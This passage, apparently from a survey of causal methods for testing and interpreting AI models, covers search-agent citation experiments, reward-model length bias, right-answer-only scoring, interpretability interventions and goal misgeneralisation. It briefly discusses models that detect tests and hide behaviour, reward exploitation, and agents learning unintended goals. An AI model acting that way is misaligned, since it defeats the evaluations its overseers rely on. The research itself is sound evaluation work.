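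In the original transcripts, the agent cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared at the top of a search result and 42.8% of those in fifth place. Search engines try to put better pages first, so this 42.3-point gap doesn't measure the effect of position. When Selvam and Ghosh swapped the two sources, the higher position raised the chance of a citation by only 7.9 points (95% interval 1.1 to 14.9). In 56 further pairs, the effect was 0.0 points (−5.4 to 5.4).

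The comparison isn't exact because most swaps moved a source by fewer than four places. In the main experiment, ten swaps between first and fifth place had an average effect of 30 points, but nine such swaps among the further pairs had almost no effect on average.

Headings and lists increased the number of citations to a source by 0.50 per answer (0.20 to 0.84). Their effect on whether the model cited the source at all was unclear, at 4.5 points (−1.4 to 10.4). Because the two versions also differed somewhat in wording, Selvam and Ghosh tested the layout separately by putting each sentence of the prose version on its own line of a list, without changing any words. This raised the chance of a citation by 6.7 points over all 113 pairs, but lowered it by 5.0 points in a smaller set for which they generated every answer twice. The layout alone therefore may not explain the extra citations.

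Selvam and Ghosh also regenerated 120 answers without changing anything, and 15% of the new answers differed from the originals in whether they cited the source. A tester who compared one answer before an edit with one after it could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the edit. They estimate that this randomness accounts for 45% of the variance in effects measured from single answers. By that estimate, averaging four answers per trial would reduce the total variance by about a third.

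### Rewriting an answer twice

Selvam and Ghosh compared two rewritten versions of each source and left out the original, because rewriting can change more than the layout. Tests of reward models can use the same idea. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and the training favours answers with high scores. If the reward model relies on length, the language model will learn to write longer answers even when they are no better.

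To test for this, someone could have another language model shorten long answers and see how much the scores fall. But the rewriting might also correct spelling or improve the style. *RATE* (2024) therefore rewrites each answer a second time to reverse the first change, then compares the two rewritten versions.

Suppose the extra length of an answer adds 1 point to its score, and the polish from rewriting adds 0.8:

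| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original, long | 5.0 |
| Rewritten once, short | 4.8 |
| Rewritten twice, long again | 5.8 |

Comparing the original with the short version suggests that length is worth only 0.2 points, because the polish hides most of its effect. Both rewritten versions contain the polish, so comparing them gives the correct answer of 1 point. In symbols, if the original score is $r$, the effect of length is $\tau$ and the error from rewriting is $\epsilon$, then

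$$(r + \epsilon) - (r - \tau + \epsilon) = \tau$$

The errors cancel only if they are equal in the two versions. If the second rewrite added another 0.3 points of polish, the estimate would be 1.3. Comparing the original with the version rewritten twice is a useful check, because both are long and any difference between them must come from the rewriting. *RATE* recommends checking whether the second rewrite restores the original distribution of scores.

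### Scoring only the right answers

Many tests of language models use only the questions that a model originally got right. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), for example, changes names or number formats in 677 GSM8K problems and counts a flip only when a right answer becomes wrong. This count leaves out wrong answers that become right, as in the comparison of compressed language models.

Counting only failures on problems the models originally solved can be misleading. When Hao and colleagues gave the variables descriptive English names, the models failed 30% of those problems, but average accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, from 28.3% to 27.5%. The lost answers alone would have lowered accuracy by about 8.5 points, so newly solved problems must have made up for about nine-tenths of the loss. Much of the 30% was probably variation between runs, which could be measured by giving the models the unchanged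 problems again.

Pan and Pan examine a different error, which can occur even when outputs don't vary. They gave models arithmetic problems, changed an intermediate value and checked whether the models reached the correct new answer. GLM-5.3 did so in 50.7% of all 1,000 problems, but in 58.1% of those whose original version it had solved. The original problems it solved tended to have fewer steps, and it also handled changes better in shorter problems. Differences in the number of steps account for 43% of the gap, and the rest is unexplained.

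Let $A$ be 1 if the model responds correctly to the change and 0 otherwise, and let $C$ be 1 if it solved the original problem and 0 otherwise. The gap between the score on solved problems and the score on all problems is then exactly

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C = 1)}$$

There is no gap if the two successes are unrelated, or if the model solves every original problem. Otherwise, the size of the gap can differ between models, which can change their ranking. Pan and Pan show this with two simulated models:

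| Model | Problems | Correct response to the change | Originals solved | Solved, with correct response | Score on all problems | Score on solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 507 | 515 | 299 | 50.7% | 58.1% |
| Simulated A | 10,000 | 4,500 | 8,038 | 4,050 | 45.0% | 50.4% |
| Simulated B | 10,000 | 7,000 | 250 | 77 | 70.0% | 30.8% |

Model B is better across all problems but looks worse when the test includes only solved ones. The example is extreme because B solves just 2.5% of the original problems. Among the real models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash across all problems (55.5% against 52.7%) but lower on solved ones (57.9% against 58.6%). These differences are too small to mean much.

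Limiting a test to right answers can also hide a shortcut completely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed the inserted wrong value in 12 cases, and its answer was wrong in each, so such a test would have excluded all 12. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every answer whenever the tester can calculate the right response to the edited problem.

### Models that suspect a test

A language model may detect that an input looks artificial and behave differently as a result. This matters most for tests of behaviour that a model might conceal. When an input looks like a test, for instance, the model might ignore a planted hint that it would use in ordinary work. A matched control doesn't solve this, because the main edit and the control may look equally artificial. The measured difference between them would then be accurate only for inputs that the model treats as tests. Replaying real transcripts with small changes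 makes the input more realistic, though a model may still detect a change that doesn't fit the rest of the conversation.

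## What may one conclude about what a model has learned?

People draw conclusions of very different strength from a change in a frozen model's output. The table lists six such conclusions about the horse classifier and its source tag, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The output depends on this part under this operator | Covering the tag with grey lowers the score for "horse" | Outputs before and after the edit, with repeat runs if outputs vary by chance |
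| It depends on this part more than on a control | Covering the tag lowers the score more than covering other patches | The same operator on the same amount of input elsewhere |
| The model uses a named cue | The classifier uses the source tag | Several operators, sham edits, and edits that rule out other cues in the same place |
| It will fail when the cue changes in the world | It will miss horses in photographs without tags | Knowledge of how the cue will change, and tests on inputs of that kind |
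| It computes by a particular mechanism | An internal text detector raises the score for "horse" | Interventions on internal activations, and assumptions that link them to the description |
| It understands or reasons | It knows what a horse is | A definition of the word, and whatever evidence that definition requires |

A claim doesn't follow from the ones above it. For example, the toy model that added up points for bird and background used the background but still labelled every picture correctly, whatever the background was. Some claims can also be supported without all the evidence above them. A developer who tests the horse classifier on photographs without tags can predict that it will fail without learning the mechanism.

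Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence about language models in a similar way in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from the model's activations, the activations carry information about refusal. If changing those activations makes the model refuse more often, they affect refusal on the prompts tested. But the model may normally refuse for some other reason, and the change may not work on new kinds of harmful prompt. A tester can also rerun one prompt with the change to see whether the model would have refused it, but the result applies only to that prompt.

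### Does a high Reasoning Score show reasoning?

*ISAAC* calls its measure of drug-binding models a Reasoning Score and treats reasoning as a "behavioral property" of a trained model. Its discussion more modestly says that the scores reflect sensitivity relative to its structural prior and should not count as proof of a valid mechanism. Tarantino and colleagues likewise state that their audit does not establish causal validity, and that a positive result doesn't mean the model has recovered the real mechanism of binding. Both papers therefore claim a larger or more orderly response than a control, and the word "reasoning" belongs at the bottom of the table.

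A model can ignore the drug and still get a perfect Reasoning Score of 1 under masking. Suppose it outputs the number of leucines (one of the 20 amino acids) in the protein's pocket. As long as a typical pocket edit masks at least one leucine, its output falls after pocket edits and never changes after control edits. A model that worked out the protein's whole shape before judging the fit could score below 0.5, because it would also respond to residues far from the pocket.

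This objection applies to only one measure, so someone could still define reasoning by behaviour and ask for a better test. Alan Turing took this approach in 1950, when he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of how well they converse. The approach has advantages. It matches how we judge other people's reasoning, by what they say and do, without inspecting their brains. It also lets testers compare models whose internals they can't see, and it doesn't require a machine to reach its answers the way a person does.

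In the classic objection, published in 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of limited length and looks up the right one. Its behaviour is as good as a person's, but most people would deny that it is thinking. If they are right, whether a system is reasoning depends partly on how it produces its answers.

A pocket of 85 residues has more than $10^{110}$ possible sequences, too many for any real system to be such a table. A model that responds correctly to randomly chosen edits therefore can't have memorised the answers. It could still be following any one of many compact rules, including the leucine counter.

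A behavioural definition of reasoning therefore supports stronger conclusions when it demands more behaviour. For drug binding, a reasonable definition might require the score to fall when an edit destroys the pocket, stay the same when an edit leaves binding unchanged, and respond differently to the same edit with different drugs. The leucine counter would fail the last requirement. *ISAAC* tests only one contrast, with the drug fixed, so even people who accept a behavioural definition have little reason to call its results reasoning.

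### Models that respond identically

No scoring method can remove a limit that applies to any list of tests, however long. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves this for detectors that judge whether a language model's written reasoning really produces its answer, and the argument applies to any audit.

Let $R(M)$ be the full record of model $M$'s responses to a chosen set of interventions. An audit computes its score from that record by some rule $g$, so the score is $D(M) = g(R(M))$. Suppose two models have the same record, $R(M_1) = R(M_2)$. Then

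$$D(M_1) = g(R(M_1)) = g(R(M_2)) = D(M_2)$$

The proof is almost trivial, but it applies to flip rates, Reasoning Scores, correlations and any detector trained on the responses. For example, one horse classifier might respond to the name of a particular photo archive, while another responds to any text in the corner of the image.

| Picture | Score of the model that responds to the archive's name | Score of the model that responds to any corner text |
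|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tag covered | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Control patch covered | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tag's words replaced with other words | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A tester who uses only the two covering edits gets a difference of −0.5 for both models. Repeating those edits on a million pictures won't distinguish the models if they respond alike on every picture. But the models will behave differently on photographs from another archive, and a tester can discover this immediately by replacing the words.

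Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up can't reveal which is which, but a magnet can. Mohammad and colleagues similarly conclude that a tester needs either a richer set of interventions or information from inside the model. If two models give the same output for every possible input, only information from inside the models can distinguish them.

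### Finding an edit that separates the candidates

If a tester can list the rules a model might be following, the natural next step is to look for an edit on which they disagree. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this into a procedure. It starts with every candidate that fits the ordinary data and gives each possible edit a cost. It then repeats three steps:

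1. Find the cheapest edit on which at least two remaining candidates predict different outputs.
2. Make that edit and record the real model's output.
3. Discard the candidates that predicted something else.

The procedure stops when all the remaining candidates predict the same response to every edit within a chosen limit, though they may still be different rules. If the true rule was on the original list, it is still among them, so these shared predictions must be correct, even for edits that nobody has made.

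Khanzadeh and colleagues tried this on pictures of three handwritten digits. One digit is a pointer that selects the left digit if it is small (0 to 4) and the right digit if it is large (5 to 9). The label is 1 if the selected digit is large. In the ordinary pictures, large digits are close to red and small ones close to green, so colour reveals everything that shape does.

Standard networks trained on 60,000 such pictures made no errors on held-out ones. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks disagreed with the shape rule on 26% of the edited pictures, as often as the colour rule does, so they had learned to use colour. When one training digit in ten had a random colour, the error on edited pictures fell to 3% with enough data.

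The researchers ran the audit on 18 specially built networks. They assigned each edit a distance, which was the change in hue, on a scale from 0 to 1, for recolouring a digit and 1 for swapping a digit for one of the other size. With a limit of 0.5 per edit, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per picture. The distances of these edits added up to 4.0, compared with 33.9 for random edits under the same stopping rule. The researchers checked the results against every permitted edit. In all 1,728 runs where the true rule was on the list, the shared predictions were right to within 0.05.

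A limit of 0.5 excludes all digit swaps, so these results guarantee nothing about them. Searching for the smallest separating edit can also be slow, because deciding whether one exists below a given size is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The most serious limitation is that the list of candidate rules must include the true one. Nobody can write down every rule a natural image classifier might follow, and if the true rule is missing, the procedure can still stop and report agreement.

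### Interventions inside the network

Researchers test claims about a network's mechanism by changing its internal activations while it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes testing whether a component is necessary for a behaviour from testing whether it is sufficient. The component is necessary if the behaviour disappears when researchers remove it, and sufficient if the behaviour appears when they copy only its activation into a run that otherwise lacks the relevant information.

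Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, extends this to a whole description of what a network does. Researchers match each variable in the description, such as "the pointer is large", to a part of the network. The description is correct if changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. Researchers usually test this with an interchange intervention, which replaces that part's activation with the one it had on another input.

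The digit task without the colours is a small example. The picture shows the pointer 7, with 2 on the left and 9 on the right. The 7 selects the 9, so the answer is 1. Suppose someone says the network has one unit that represents the pointer's size and decides which digit counts. If the pointer were a 3, it would select the 2 and the answer would be 0.

| Test | Predicted by the description | Network that works as described | Network with a bypass |
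|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Replace the 7 with a 3 in the picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the picture, but give the pointer unit its value for a 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the network with a bypass, the pointer unit registers the pointer's size, but nothing depends on the unit because a separate route makes the selection. Every edit to the picture changes both routes together, so these edits can't tell the networks apart, but the interchange intervention can. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of outputs that match the description's predictions when researchers repeat the intervention over many pairs of inputs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes this as a graded measure of how faithful a description is.

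Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks with bypasses and audited them using only candidate descriptions that incorrectly gave the pointer unit a role. The procedure only makes interventions whose outcomes the candidates disagree on, so it can miss a mistake they all share. When the audit included interventions on the unit and allowed a cost of up to 1, 97% of runs ended with a false guarantee. Twenty more random interventions exposed 69% of these. An audit should therefore include some interventions whose outcomes all the candidates agree on.

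Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) construct a similar decoy in *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each input to one of several modules called experts. Suppose three experts are labelled "add 1", "double" and "square", and the task is to double 3. In one model, the experts compute the answer. In the other, a shared route computes it and every expert contributes zero, although the router still selects the expert with the right label.

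| Expert that runs | Output if the experts do the work | Output if the experts are idle |
|---|---|---|
| "Double", chosen by the router | 6 | 6 |
| "Add 1", forced by the tester | 4 | 6 |
| "Square", forced by the tester | 9 | 6 |

Both models always give the right answer and choose the expert with the right label. They differ only when a tester forces another route. The paper proves that one can build an idle version for any finite set of operations. If a tester forces one of $K$ experts at random, and the experts' operations would all give different results, the idle model's output matches the forced operation only $1/K$ of the time, which is a third here.

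### What internal interventions assume

A successful internal intervention can also mislead. According to Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, researchers who copy activations between runs take for granted that the chosen components include all the routes that matter, that the change doesn't activate a dormant route, and that the output they measure reflects the behaviour they want to explain. Lin and Liu cite a case in which researchers had identified one direction with a feature, but activating a perpendicular direction in the same part of the network changed the behaviour in the same way.

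None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu examined had a section stating such assumptions, and five treated a measure of success as causal evidence without stating what else had to be true. Lin and Liu chose the ten deliberately, so these numbers don't show how common the problem is.

A variable in the description of a network may correspond to a pattern across thousands of units, and researchers often search for that pattern by optimisation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found that, with flexible non-linear matching, interchange intervention accuracy exceeded 80% even in networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing. Allowing only linear matches avoids this problem but misses anything the network encodes non-linearly. Running the same search on an untrained network would be a useful control, much like the randomisation check for attribution maps.

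A single accuracy figure can also combine inputs on which a description works with others on which it fails. A description that fits 80% of interchanges might be roughly right everywhere, or exactly right for one kind of input and wrong for another. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate the inputs on which a description works from those on which it fails, and look for what distinguishes the two groups.

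### Which goal has an agent learned?

The same uncertainty applies to goals. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a reward. If two goals would lead to the same actions throughout training, rewarding those actions won't favour either goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that when an intended and an unintended goal have the same best strategies in every training situation, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the unintended one. That agent will do very badly by the intended goal if the two goals differ enough in other situations.

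*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward when it reaches a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually went past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

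Moving the coin separates "get the coin" from "go to the end", but "go to the end" could mean moving right or reaching the wall. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent went through it in all 114 cases where it reached it. However, the agent's critic, a second part that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall. So the agent contained two different substitutes for the coin, moving right and reaching the wall, and there may be no single answer to what goal it learned.

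The agent may have learned to move right, but since it always started at the left, it might instead have learned to move away from its starting point. Starting it at the right-hand end would distinguish between the two.

It is also unclear whether the agent ignored the coin entirely. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and the trained agent missed it less often than that. But *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. The two groups studied different agents, so both findings could be correct.

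Including a few training levels in which the intended goal and its substitute diverge can greatly affect which one an agent learns. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, agents pursued the coin much more often when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a training process that favours levels on which the agent falls far short of the best possible reward, which tend to be those where the goals diverge. In one maze game, agents trained this way learned the intended goal when only 1% of the available levels distinguished it from the substitute, while agents trained on randomly selected levels did not. All these remedies require some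 training levels in which the goals diverge.

Researchers have also tried to predict which goal an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. Most agents trained on one object and then another. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. The choices were orderly enough that a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, so the last goal an agent trained on is not enough to predict what it will favour.

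Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their mazes, where agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Apparently, no general rule about which features agents prefer holds even across these two simple settings.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced a related failure in a small language model. They first trained it to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions marked A and refuses questions marked B, while "Bob" does the reverse. After this training, the model got 40% of questions right with either mark. They then rewarded it for right answers to questions marked A. Accuracy on these rose to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions marked B fell to zero, because the model now always answered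 as Alice. A character that answered both kinds would have earned as much reward, but the earlier training had not included one. The researchers designed the experiment to produce this failure, so it shows that the failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

All these experiments identify goals by behaviour. Langosco and colleagues make this explicit by comparing the probability of an agent's path if the agent is pursuing some reward with the path's probability under a policy that isn't optimising anything. In a small grid, an agent that reliably went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

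*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that behaviour alone is not enough to judge whether an agent is goal-directed, because an agent with a mistaken map may miss its goal while acting sensibly on what it believes. The study therefore decodes a map from a language model's activations and judges the model's moves against it. But a probe can decode information that a model doesn't use, so the map also needs to be tested by intervention. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that behavioural and representational approaches both tend to treat a goal as something inside the agent, when it may be a pattern that arises between the agent and its surroundings. A developer doesn't have to settle this dispute to predict where a CoinRun agent will go, but would have to settle it to find the goal inside the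 network and alter it.
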